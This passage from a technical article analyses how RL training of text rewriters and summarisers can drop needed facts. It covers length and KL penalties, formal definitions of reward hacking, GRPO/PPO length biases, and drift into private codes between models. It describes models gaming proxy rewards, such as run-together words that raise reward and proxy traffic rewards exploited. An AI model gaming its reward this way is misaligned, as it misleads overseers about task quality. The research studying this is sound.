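With no token penalty, keeping the allergy note raises the average reward, but only by 0.01. In 99 of every 100 tasks, the reward doesn't depend on the note but still varies for other reasons, so training might lose the note by chance. The cause would then be weak optimisation rather than a token penalty, though both could produce the same summary.

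A KL penalty stops the rewriter short of the extreme. If the rest of the text stays the same, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the starting model's odds of keeping an item by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the item's effect on the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If the starting model keeps the allergy note 90% of the time, the trained one keeps it 87% of the time at β = 0.05 and 69% at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which *Right in the Right Way* used for story writing, it keeps the note less than once in 100,000 summaries. The penalty also preserves bad content. At β = 0.05, a starting model that included the peanut-farming question 90% of the time would still include it 79% of the time after training.

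A length penalty also rewards a means as if it were an end, since designers usually want short text because it costs less or is easier to use. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly a small reward of this kind can go wrong. In its example, an agent waits in an ordinary state for about 100 steps, passes through an intermediate state where it loses 1 point, and reaches a goal worth 20 points. Repeating this cycle earns roughly 0.19 points per step. If a faulty proxy instead gives 1 point for the intermediate state, the agent maximizes the proxy by staying there forever. Under the true reward, it then loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result. The proxy's reward for the intermediate state is small, but the agent can collect it at every step. Brevity has the same advantage over the allergy note, because the length penalty rewards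 it on every task.

### How much a lossy summary can cost

Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, approach the problem through information theory. In their setting, a rewriter keeps updating a summary of limited length as new text arrives, and a frozen agent acts on the summary and the latest observation. Their Theorem 1 limits how much reward the compression can cost:

average of |*V*\*(*H*) − *V*\*(*z*)| ≤ [ √2 · *R*max / (1 − γ)² ] · √( largest *I*(*Y*; *H* | *z*) )

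- *H* is the full history and *z* is the summary. *V*\*(*H*) and *V*\*(*z*) are the highest total rewards that an agent could expect to earn with each.
- *R*max is the largest possible reward in one step. Rewards lie between −*R*max and *R*max.
- γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10.
- *Y* is whatever determines the reward, such as the answers to questions that will come later.
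- *I*(*Y*; *H* | *z*) is the information about *Y* that is in the history but missing from the summary. The unit is the nat, and a fair coin flip carries about 0.69 nats. The theorem uses the step with the greatest loss.

The proof starts with two beliefs about *Y*, one formed from the history and one from the summary. The amount of information missing from the summary limits how far apart these beliefs can be on average. This limits the error in the expected reward at each step, and the errors add up over later steps. If the summary is missing nothing relevant, the loss is zero.

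The bound is very loose, however. With γ = 0.9, *R*max = 1 and a loss of 0.01 nats, about a seventieth of the information in a coin flip, the bound is 1.414 × 100 × 0.1, or about 14. Total rewards must lie between −10 and 10, so the gap can never exceed 20. At 0.02 nats the bound reaches 20 and rules out nothing. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 would require a loss of no more than 0.00005 nats. The theorem supports the advice to preserve relevant information, but an engineer can't use it to judge whether a particular summary is good enough.

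The theorem also compares the best possible agents, while the real reader is frozen. An ideal agent would ignore the question about peanut farming, so extra information never does harm in this theory. It can do harm with a real reader, as the hand-made deletions in Li and colleagues' experiment showed. The bound also does not distinguish plain English from a private code, because "vex vex" would carry as much information as "peanut allergy" for an agent that knew the code.

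The theorem also assumes that the history affects the reward only through *Y*. Jeong and colleagues show that if this holds only approximately, with *Y* missing up to ε of the reward at each step, the bound grows by 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, this adds 1, however good the summary is. The part of the reward that *Y* misses is the counterpart of an unmentioned attribute. The reward itself may also be a proxy, and the theorem does not guarantee that the summary keeps information that matters only to the intended objective.

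A rewriter that repeatedly works from its own previous summary can't recover a detail it has dropped unless the detail appears again. Jeong and colleagues prove that if each update loses at most a certain amount of relevant information, the total loss after *t* updates is at most *t* times that amount.

A token limit also forces some loss once there is more relevant information than the summary can hold. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 500 tokens could in principle encode more than 8,000 yes-or-no facts, but ordinary prose is far less dense, so a summary fills up much sooner.

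### Inventing content instead of omitting it

A natural remedy is to reward the summary for how well it predicts *Y*, but Jeong and colleagues show in Lemma 1 that this reward can fail to penalize invented content. Suppose a summary has one part that carries all the useful information and another that the rewriter made up. If the invented part depends only on the useful part, and not on the history or on *Y*, the summary predicts *Y* exactly as well as the useful part alone.

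For example, "Peanut allergy" and "Peanut allergy, diagnosed in hospital in 2019" may be equally useful for predicting the right dinner, even if the source never mentioned a hospital. A reward for prediction alone would then give both the same score. This argument doesn't show that a rewriter must invent details, but Jeong and colleagues expect a language model with spare room to fill it with plausible text. A penalty per token would discourage the invented diagnosis, but a large enough penalty would also make the rewriter drop the allergy.

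They add a second reward that measures how much the new summary depends on the previous summary and the latest input. In their experiments, the two rewards together did better than the task reward alone. Made-up details add little to the second reward because the input doesn't make them more likely, but true and useless details can add a lot, so this reward can't determine which facts to keep.

### Misweighting, ontology and scope

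In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort reward errors into three kinds. They built nine faulty proxy rewards for simulated traffic, an epidemic, an Atari game and blood glucose control, trained agents on the proxies and measured the true reward.

**Misweighting** means that the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong weights. In their traffic simulation, for example, a reward can give too little weight to acceleration, and therefore to emissions. In the recipe system, counting an allergic reaction as an ordinary failure is a misweighting, and so is setting the brevity bonus too high.

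**Ontological** errors use a different quantity to stand for the same idea. Pan and colleagues replaced commuting time with average speed in the reward, and their larger models learned to stop cars from joining a motorway so that the traffic already on it could go faster. Similarly, Li and colleagues used matching words to stand for writing in the user's voice.

A reward has a **scope** error when it measures the right thing in too narrow a domain. A city that monitors speeds only on motorways may push congestion onto local streets. The reward for a user summary has this error if it is based only on recipe requests but the company also uses the summary to book restaurants. Training with one reader model and deploying with another can cause the same problem.

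Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward: one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors, and the only scope error. Nine hand-built cases are too few to rank the three kinds of error by danger, and none involved a rewriter. The kinds can also be hard to tell apart. Pan and colleagues classify ignoring the political cost of epidemic rules as ontological, but one could equally call it a weight of zero. The classification still helps in choosing a repair, because changing a weight won't fix a metric that measures the wrong thing, and a better metric won't help if the training tasks never require the missing fact.

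### Formal definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a property of two rewards and not of a trained model. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies (ways of behaving) that they rank in opposite orders:

*J*proxy(π) > *J*proxy(π′) and *J*true(π) < *J*true(π′)

One theoretical example is a cleaning robot with three rooms, each worth 1 point. A proxy reward that omits one room is safe as long as the robot makes a fixed choice of which rooms to clean. A proxy that omits two rooms is unsafe because it scores cleaning the remaining room above cleaning the other two, which are worth more together. The same holds for a rewriter that chooses which of three equally valuable facts to keep. Details can safely be left out of a reward only if, together, they matter no more than any single detail that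 stays in. Leaving out an allergy would fail this test on its own if the allergy were 50 times as important as any other detail.

Even the safe case becomes hackable when behaviour can be random. A robot that cleans one rewarded room half the time scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while a robot that always cleans the omitted room scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows more generally that if the available policies include a continuous range of probabilities in every direction, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Language models choose words by probability, so almost any imperfect reward for a rewriter is hackable.

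If the set of policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies exist under a technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and also stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking, because training may never reach the policies that make it hackable.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines misspecification strictly in the same way, as any failure of the proxy to preserve the true order of preference. Taken over all random policies, this definition covers nearly every reward anyone would use. The earlier definition is milder because it applies only when the *best* behaviour changes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that even a single number can represent the ordering needed for a particular task perfectly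 well.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which for a rewriter would naturally be the model before training. A reasonable proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

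The correlation requirement also explains how a reward can look sound before training. If the untrained rewriter nearly always keeps allergies, few of its summaries will score well but lead to an unsafe dinner. Training then leads the rewriter to produce kinds of summaries that the designers have rarely seen.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty for moving away from the base policy can prevent this, and they recommend measuring that movement with χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead of the usual KL divergence. The two measures differ greatly when training makes a rare behavior routine. If the base model omits the allergy in 1% of summaries and the trained model always omits it, the KL divergence for this choice alone is ln 100, or about 4.6, and the χ² divergence is 99. If the base model already omitted the allergy half the time, the figures would be about 0.7 and 1, so neither penalty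 would offer much protection.

In the chatbot experiment, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. The true reward was 16.37 for the base policy and fell to 9.16 after training without a penalty. It reached 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold is useful for deciding whether to deploy a trained model, but not for judging a single deletion. Suppose training raises the recipe system's ordinary success rate by 15 percentage points, worth 0.15, and removes the allergy note. If a reaction is 50 times as bad as an ordinary failure, losing the note subtracts 0.5, so the system is worse than before and this is reward hacking. If a reaction is only 10 times as bad, losing the note subtracts 0.10, so the system is still better than before. Their definition doesn't count this as hacking, even though restoring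 the note would improve the system further.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists under-investment in unmeasured quality as a separate mechanism from exploiting a learned reward, gaming visible tests or tampering with the environment. Most omissions by rewriters would belong in this category, because a rewriter can save 12 tokens by dropping an allergy note without having to find a loophole.

### Restoring the content

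The recipe example suggests a direct test of whether a deletion was an error. An evaluator restores the deleted content without changing anything else, reruns the reader model, and measures both the intended objective and the training reward, including any length penalty.

| What happens when the content returns | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The intended objective does not improve | The deletion was correct |
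| The intended objective improves but the training reward does not | The reward was wrong |
| Both improve | The optimisation was too weak |

Restoring the question about peanut farming makes the dinners worse, so deleting it was correct. When the reward subtracts 0.002 per token, restoring the allergy note improves the outcome for users but lowers the reward by 0.014, so the reward was wrong. If there is no token penalty and training lost the note by chance, restoring it improves both the outcome and the reward.

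The test has to cover all the cases that the rewriter can't tell apart, because one bad example proves that information was lost but not that the rewriter had a better policy available. In the self-help review, restoring the keyword "meaning" would probably have improved the text, but deleting such uncertain keywords may still have been the best rule on average.

Measuring the value of a rarely needed fact takes a large random sample. If a note matters in 1% of tasks, a sample needs about 300 tasks to have a 95% chance of including at least one where it matters. Choosing tasks where the note should matter is more efficient, provided the results are then weighted by how often such tasks occur.

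Duplicates can also hide an error. If a prompt mentions an allergy twice and the rewriter removes both mentions, restoring either one helps. If it removes only one, restoring it changes nothing, and someone might wrongly conclude that allergies don't matter. Restored text also makes the prompt longer, which may affect the reader on its own. Adding irrelevant text of the same length to another copy would separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

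Measuring the intended objective is the hardest part, because designers who could compute it would have used it as the reward. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) recommends testing on held-out proxies, which are measures not used in training, as well as on held-out examples. For a rewriter, the proxies might include human ratings, questions about facts in the source, or different tasks. Wu and colleagues' 19 further tests of their user summaries served this purpose. A result like the drop in accuracy on users' ages would justify restoring some content.

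Li and colleagues ran part of the test in reverse by deleting sections by hand, but they judged the results only by word-matching scores. Those scores are good evidence that most of the deletions suited the reward, but they don't show whether the users would have wanted their own style descriptions back.

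## Why training changes the length of the text

A rewriter's texts can shrink or grow during training even if the reward has no term for length. The reward, the training tasks and the algorithm's arithmetic can each change the length, sometimes in opposite directions within one run. Most of the careful measurements come from reasoning models, which write long solutions to mathematics or programming problems before they answer.

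A language model stops writing when it produces an end token. Training shortens the text if it makes that token more likely at earlier positions, and lengthens the text if it makes the token less likely there.

### Charges for every token

The most obvious force is an explicit length penalty:

reward = success − *c* · length

This pushes towards shorter texts, and the recipe example showed when it makes dropping a fact worthwhile. Under GRPO the push is harder to predict. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) works through a version in which correct outputs pay for their length and wrong ones score 0. If *p* is the share of outputs that are correct, a correct output has this advantage before GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

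(1 − *p*) − *c* · (length − *p* · average length of the correct outputs)

Suppose one output in four is correct, it has 200 tokens, and *c* is 0.001. The formula compares its length with 50 tokens instead of 200, so its advantage falls from 0.75 to 0.60, even though no other correct output was shorter. On difficult sources, the penalty therefore removes part of the credit an output gets for being correct.

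The KL penalty also discourages length, though less visibly. It is β times the log ratio of the rewriter's probability to the starting model's, summed over all tokens. The expected penalty at each token is never negative, so longer outputs receive less reward, as *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out. If the log ratio averages 0.02 per token and β is 0.05, the penalty is 0.1 for 100 tokens and 0.5 for 500, or 0.001 per token.

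According to *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a sum of this kind also favours changing a few tokens sharply over changing many. Stopping early is one such change. If the starting model would stop after a given sentence 5% of the time and the trained model always stops there, this adds ln 20, or about 3.0, to the sum, however many tokens the early stop removes.

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every output earned the same reward, so the advantages were zero and only the KL penalty affected training. The outputs soon fell below 80 tokens. They think this happened because shorter outputs had a lower penalty. Whether that is true depends on the code, because the original GRPO formula averages the penalty over each output's tokens instead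 of adding it up.

### Rewards paid at the end

Discounting makes a reward worth less the later it arrives:

value = γ^*T* · reward

Discounting multiplies the final reward by γ^*T*, where γ is the discount factor and *T* is the number of tokens. With γ = 0.99, a success worth 1 is worth 0.90 after 10 tokens and 0.37 after 100, so the model does better by finishing sooner. If a failure scores −1, the penalty shrinks in the same way, so the model does better by finishing later. But Fatemi and colleagues note that language-model training commonly sets γ to 1, which removes both incentives.

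PPO has another setting, λ, that reduces the effect of a late reward on earlier tokens even when γ is 1. After each token, the value model predicts the final reward, and PPO calculates a token's advantage from later changes in that prediction. The final reward has weight λ^*n* in the advantage of a token *n* positions from the end. At the usual λ of 0.95, that weight is 0.60 ten tokens before the end and 0.006 a hundred tokens before it, so the advantages of early tokens depend almost entirely on the value model's predictions.

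Bad predictions from the value model can then shorten the text. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a model on competition mathematics, and its outputs quickly became much shorter and less accurate. The reward came from a rule-based answer checker and was unlikely to favor any particular length. The problem came from the value model, which started as a copy of a model trained to score finished texts and gave unfinished ones low scores. Its predictions rose as each text went on, and PPO credited the early tokens with the rise. Training the value model first, and using λ = 1 for it, raised the score from 5.6 to 49.0.

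### Dividing by the length of the output

GRPO averages over the tokens of each output before it averages over outputs, so each token gets the weight

*A* / length

where *A* is the advantage. The table compares outputs of 10 and 100 tokens.

| | Weight per token, 10 tokens | Weight per token, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Success (*A* = +1) | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| Failure (*A* = −1) | −0.10 | −0.01 |

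Each token of the short success gets ten times the reward of a token in the long one, and each token of the long failure gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in the short one. Training therefore favours shorter successes and longer failures. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) described this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and proposed a fix called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of by the text's length. With a constant of 100, every token in the table gets +0.01 or −0.01, whatever the length of its text.

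The researchers compared the two versions on school competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Outputs grew under both while the reward was rising, so the bias doesn't explain all of the growth. Under GRPO, outputs kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter on the test problems. The researchers found the same bias in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, which divided by output length although the PPO formula doesn't.

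Fatemi and colleagues object to part of this argument because dividing by length gives every output the same total weight. A longer output has a larger divisor, but its sum also has more terms. They reach a similar conclusion by considering the end token. Training makes the model less likely to stop where a failed text stopped and more likely to stop where a successful one did.

A tally from *Cliff* (2026) helps reconcile the two accounts. It adds the weights of all the ordinary tokens, which keep a text going, and subtracts the weights of the end tokens. Without division by length, the total is positive only if correct outputs are longer on average than incorrect ones. Suppose two successes have 50 tokens each and two failures have 10 and 100. The total is 50 + 50 − 10 − 100 = −10, which means shorter texts. With division by length, the total is +0.14, which means longer texts, because the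 10-token failure now counts heavily against stopping early. The tally is rough, since it treats every position as an equally likely place to stop, but it shows that changing the algorithm can reverse the direction of the length change even when the texts and rewards stay the same.

Liu, Yin and colleagues observed such a reversal in practice in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026). They trained the same model on images and questions, changing only the loss function. GRPO made its outputs longer, while GSPO, a variant that clips whole outputs instead of single tokens, made them shorter. They explain that clipping discarded more failures than successes, so the successes' push toward shorter outputs dominated. GSPO's effect also depended on the training tasks. It shortened outputs when the model trained only on a broad set of science and chart questions, but lengthened them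 when the researchers added harder mathematics.

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation, which matters when there is a length penalty. Suppose the recipe system subtracts 0.0005 from the reward for each token. The 12-token allergy note then lowers the reward by 0.006 but adds 0.01 on average, so the best policy keeps it. Now take four summaries, two with the note, and a request for which allergies don't matter. All four succeed, and their rewards differ only by 0.006. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference into advantages of −1 with the note and +1 without it, and a penalty of a millionth per token would give the same result. When the note does matter, the signs are reversed but the size is the same. Since the note matters in 1% of tasks, 99 groups push the policy towards dropping it for each one that pushes towards keeping it.

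Without that division, the 99 differences of 0.006 add up to about 0.59, less than the single difference of about 0.99, so training keeps the note. Real groups also contain rewrites that fail for other reasons, which reduces the distortion. Still, standard GRPO could train the rewriter to delete a fact even when keeping it would earn a higher average reward.

### Stopping and being cut off

With no length penalty, a harmless extra sentence leaves the reward unchanged, so the reward doesn't discourage it and the length can drift. *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025) reports both extremes in a small model trained on arithmetic. In some runs the outputs grew until they hit the token limit, and in others they shrank to as few as 10 tokens. In the paper's example of shrinking, a reward for giving an integer rose sharply as the outputs became little more than digits, so that reward was at least part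 of the cause.

Some rewards favour longer outputs. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), scores learned from human preferences rose with length, and PPO made the outputs longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that GRPO doubled the average response on a chat test from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When the same starting model was trained with a corrected reward, its responses averaged 1,178 tokens and its score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so the model could improve without writing longer responses.

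Token limits work the other way:

reward = score of the first *L* tokens

A reasoning model that runs out of tokens usually fails because it hasn't given an answer, so training favours shorter outputs. Some systems also penalise outputs that are cut off. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes a summariser that scored −1 whenever it produced no end token within about 50 tokens. *DAPO* (2025) tried ignoring cut-off outputs, and also tried a penalty that grows as the output nears the limit, because a sudden penalty can add noise to the reward.

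When a rewriter runs out of tokens, the reader model still receives the truncated text. If the important facts come first, the reader may well succeed, and the reward will not penalise the truncation unless the designers add a rule for it. Training with a token limit may therefore lead the rewriter to put useful facts early, while the limit cuts off facts near the end.

### Shorter solutions to mathematics problems

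Fatemi and colleagues argue that outputs grow mainly because models fail, not because longer reasoning is better. When they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on four unsolvable problems, where the reward was always −0.5, its outputs became longer as the loss fell. They expected outputs to become shorter on problems that a model sometimes solves. They trained two models with PPO on eight such problems, with no reward for brevity.

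| Test | Tokens, 1.5B model | Accuracy (%) | Tokens, 7B model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 84.2 → 81.0 | 3,718 → 2,041 | 92.9 → 90.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 32.5 → 30.0 | 10,510 → 6,632 | 53.3 → 51.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 70.6 → 69.4 | 5,674 → 3,220 | 89.4 → 88.1 |
| MMLU-STEM | 2,597 → 821 | 40.6 → 53.1 | 1,093 → 701 | 50.7 → 58.1 |

The researchers say that accuracy was maintained. It rose slightly on average because of a gain on science questions, but it fell in all six mathematics comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.2 points. The researchers also picked checkpoints that gave short and reasonably accurate responses, which makes the result look better. Even so, the models had evidently been writing a lot of text they didn't need.

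A larger comparison found that outputs can also become too short. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models with different length penalties but otherwise the same set-up. In many of the comparisons, accuracy peaked at a middle length. On AIME 2024, one model scored 24.7% with outputs of about 6,600 tokens. Without a penalty, it used more than 12,000 tokens and scored 19.5%. With longer outputs, the most common answer to a problem was right more often, but individual answers varied more. On the hardest test, two of the models did best at the longest lengths tried.

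Two side results suggest caution in explaining changes in length. In early runs, the researchers made 16 updates from each batch of samples, and outputs became shorter and less accurate. When they made one update per batch, outputs grew steadily longer and accuracy held. Outputs also grew longer when the researchers trained on only the shortest 8 of every 16. They suspect that the model never learned to avoid long failures because these were left out of training.

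### What carries over to rewriters

The arithmetic of KL penalties, end tokens and division by length applies to any text that a model learns to write. Division by length may matter more for rewriters, because their texts can be very short. Adding 5 tokens to a 5-token text halves the weight of each token, while adding 5 tokens to a 5,000-token text hardly changes it. The fading caused by λ matters less over a 20-token query than over a 10,000-token solution.

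Training won't necessarily change the length of user summaries in the same direction as math solutions. In Fatemi and colleagues' data, wrong solutions were usually longer than right ones (11,519 tokens versus 3,518 for one model on MATH-500). But a user summary may fail because it is too short and leaves out a fact the reader needed. If most of the failed summaries are the shorter ones, the same algorithm will make summaries longer.

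The accuracy results carry over to rewriting even less. A reasoning model uses its tokens to work out an answer, and it can usually rederive a missing step because it still has the question, but a reader model can't rederive a flight number that the rewriter left out. So the fact that a model can solve problems with half the tokens is little evidence that a rewriter can safely halve a summary.

### Comparing forms of length control

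Several length rewards were in use before these studies. In *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, Jie, Meng and colleagues (2023) gave summarisers linear penalties for missing an exact target, exceeding an upper limit, falling below a lower limit or falling outside a range. Their length reward didn't depend on the article, so they added a supervised training term to protect summary quality. In the table, *L* is the length of the text, *T* is the target or limit, and *S* is the length of the source.

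| Control | Penalty | Cost of one more token |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token | *c* · *L* | *c* at every length |
| Exact target | *c* · \|*L* − *T*\| | Negative below *T*, *c* above it |
| Upper limit | *c* · max(0, *L* − *T*) | Zero up to *T*, then *c* |
| One-sided quadratic | *c* · max(0, *L* − *T*)² | Zero up to *T*, then rising |
| Ratio to the source | *c* · *L* / *S* | *c* / *S*, so highest for short sources |

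None of these forces an omission, because a large enough reward for keeping a fact can outweigh any of them. A hard cap does force an omission if the necessary facts don't fit even in their most compact wording. A lower limit never favours an omission, but it can favour padding, and so can an exact target longer than the facts require.

The 12-token allergy note, worth 0.01, shows how the softer penalties differ. With a limit of 100 tokens, adding the note to an 80-token summary incurs no penalty. Adding it to a 140-token summary increases a linear penalty of 0.002 per token by 0.024, and a quadratic penalty with *c* = 0.0001 by 0.110. The quadratic penalty rises slowly just above the limit and steeply further out, so it can force the rewriter to cut heavily from a source that is full of important facts.

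A ratio-based length penalty does the most harm to short, dense sources. With *c* = 0.8, the penalty for including the note is 0.0024 when the source has 4,000 tokens and 0.024 when it has 400. The rewriter keeps the note in the first case and drops it in the second, although the user's allergy is the same in both. Basing each source's length limit on the number of necessary facts it contains would avoid this, but someone would have to identify those facts first.

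Relative penalties have a different weakness. Nohara and colleagues tested one that compares the length of each correct output with the average length of the other correct outputs for the same problem. A correct output always scores more than a wrong one, so the penalty never rewards failure. But the average falls as the outputs get shorter, so the pressure to shorten them never ends. A rewriter trained with this penalty would keep being rewarded for removing anything that the current task didn't need.

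### Length and content

The peanut example showed that a shorter text can keep every fact. A longer text can also lose facts. For example, the note "BA142, Delhi, 4 May, 03:10, seat 22A" could be rewritten as "The user has an early flight from Delhi in the spring and would like to prepare for it in good time", which is much longer but omits the flight number, date, time and seat.

Length can also look normal while the language breaks down. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, some of the smallest summarisers learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Their reward went up, but a GPT judge preferred their summaries to the reference summaries less than 20% of the time. A useful evaluation would therefore report content recall as well as length.

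### Separating the algorithm from the reward

To test whether the algorithm shortened a rewriter's texts, researchers could train the rewriter twice with the same reward, sources, reader model and starting point, dividing by output length in one run and by a constant in the other. They would need to repeat each version with several random seeds, because lengths can drift by chance. If the texts get shorter only in the first version, the division by length is responsible. In further pairs of runs, researchers could switch off the KL penalty or the division by the standard deviation. Randomly reassigning the rewards within each group would be a weaker test, because every text would have an average advantage of zero and the length bias would mostly cancel.

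Scoring both finished rewriters on the training reward and the intended objective would then show whether the reward was wrong or the optimisation was weak, as in the test that restores deleted content. Counting the facts that can be recovered from each rewriter's output would show whether omitted facts account for any of the difference in length.

The prompt-rewriter results described earlier don't include such a comparison. Li and colleagues, for example, varied the rewriter's starting point and size, but not how the loss treats length.

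*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* studies a closer case, models that summarise Reddit posts. Its experiment kept the same learned measure of quality but turned on "reward whitening", which rescales the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. The summaries became shorter, and the judge preferred them less often. So a setting in the algorithm can shorten a rewriter's text, at least when the reward scores the text directly. The preference scores don't show whether the shorter summaries left out facts or only used fewer words.

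## Experiments that measure the intermediate text directly

Translation experiments can distinguish losing facts from using fewer words, because a human translation shows what the intermediate text should contain. Researchers can then score the intermediate text and the final output separately in the same training run. Studies of question rewriting and search queries use cruder measures, such as word counts, repeated terms and exact copies, but cover a wider range of reader models.

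### From French to German through English

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) chained two small translation models. The rewriter turned French image captions into English, and the reader turned that English into German. Both models had already learned translation from transcripts of talks. Lee and colleagues then trained them together on about 30,000 captions. The rewriter's reward was the log probability that the reader gave to the correct German caption. The researchers used human-written English captions for the same images only for evaluation.

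| Training on the captions | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| German model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models, downstream reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both models, with an image reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both models, with a language-model reward | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both models, with both extra rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the downstream reward alone, German BLEU rose by 8.2 points while English BLEU fell by 14.8. Most of the German gain didn't depend on changing the English, since training only the German model, on English from the unchanged rewriter, raised German BLEU by 6.1 points.

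Training the German model along with the rewriter also makes it possible for a code to develop between them. If the rewriter starts to use an English word in an odd way, the German model can learn the new meaning. A frozen reader model can't learn new meanings, although a rewriter may still find strange words that the reader already responds to. Lee and colleagues report no run with a trained rewriter and a frozen German model, so it is unclear how much of the drift required joint training.

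Lee and colleagues also had to limit the length of the English messages. The reward did not encourage the rewriter to produce an end token, and it tended to repeat the same word. This did not affect the German model, because it had learned from correct translations where to stop. But the extra words lower BLEU, so a low English score could have meant only that the messages were too long. They therefore capped each message at the length of its French source. The drop to 12.38 happened with this cap in place, so the rewriter must have been choosing different words.

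### Why BLEU overstates the loss

One of the trained rewriters used "punk" to mean "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, but among 35 captions whose human English version contained "child", the rewriter used "punk" 15 times. From the message "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", the German model produced a sentence meaning "a child sits on a rock", which matched the human German caption exactly.

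BLEU counts "punk" as an error in every word sequence that contains it. Suppose the human caption is "a child sits on a rock" and the message is "a punk sits on a rock". Five of the six words match, but only three of the five pairs, two of the four triples and one of the three four-word sequences do. The BLEU score is about 54 out of 100, although this German model loses no information. The message "a man sits on a rock" would get the same score, although it would lose the information that the person is a child.

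A toy experiment shows that descriptions can keep most of their information even when their words almost never match the intended language. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) trained a sender to describe objects with five properties and a receiver to reconstruct them from the description. When the two started with no shared language, the sender's words almost never matched the intended ones, but the receiver reconstructed new objects only slightly less accurately than in runs that began with the intended language.

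However, correct German doesn't prove that the English message contained a fact, because the German model could have filled it in. One message about an old man in a black jacket never used the word "man", but the German output mentioned a man. Lu and colleagues think "teaching" had come to mean "man" in that message. A model trained on thousands of captions might also have learned to describe an old person in black as a man.

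Some information did disappear. In another example, the French described a small child eating a snack at a table, but the German output described a child at a table reading a book. A better way to measure omission would be to freeze the finished rewriter, train a new reader model on its messages, and count the facts that the new model can recover. Giving the messages to an ordinary English reader would instead measure how much anyone outside the pair can use.

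### Restoring the English

Lee and colleagues rewarded fluency directly, using a separate language model trained on ordinary English to score how probable each message was. English BLEU recovered from 12.38 to 21.63 with a model trained on Wikipedia text, and to 25.05 with one trained on image captions.

This reward restored grammar much more than content. On a set of talks, Lee and colleagues checked how often a word from the human translation also appeared in the rewriter's version. For the word "to", the rate rose from 22% to 55%. For nouns it rose only from 38% to 39%, and for adjectives it fell from 32% to 21%. The rewriter also produced too many quotation marks, which are common in the text used to train language models but rare in captions.

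The image reward, which targeted meaning, came from a model that matches captions with pictures. It was high when the English message fitted the image that the French caption described. On its own, it raised English BLEU by less than two points. Together with the fluency reward, it raised the rates to 43% for nouns and 33% for adjectives, and the researchers no longer found swapped words like "punk".

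The caption about the old man shows the difference. The German is translated here into English.

| Rewards | English message | Meaning of the German output |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream only | "a old teaching black watching on the table table table…" | An older man in a black shirt looks at the table |
| With fluency | "a old man in a jacket looking on the table" | An elderly man in a jacket watches a table |
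| With fluency and images | "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table" | An older man in a black jacket looks at the table |

The fluent message left out the colour, which the nearly unreadable message included. Someone who checked only whether the English made sense would have preferred the fluent message.

The downstream reward may not be the only cause of the drift, because every run with an extra reward also produced better German than the run without one. The private code was therefore probably not the best available way to get good German, and the optimisation had settled on a mediocre solution. This isn't certain, because the reward was a log probability and the table reports BLEU.

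Lu and colleagues found evidence that the reward encourages drift as well. Their method, seeded iterated learning, needs neither images nor a fluency score. It repeats the following steps:

1. Copy the rewriter, and train the copy and the reader model on the task for a limited time.
2. Have the copy translate a set of sentences.
3. Train the original rewriter briefly to imitate those translations.
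4. Let the reader model adjust to the result.

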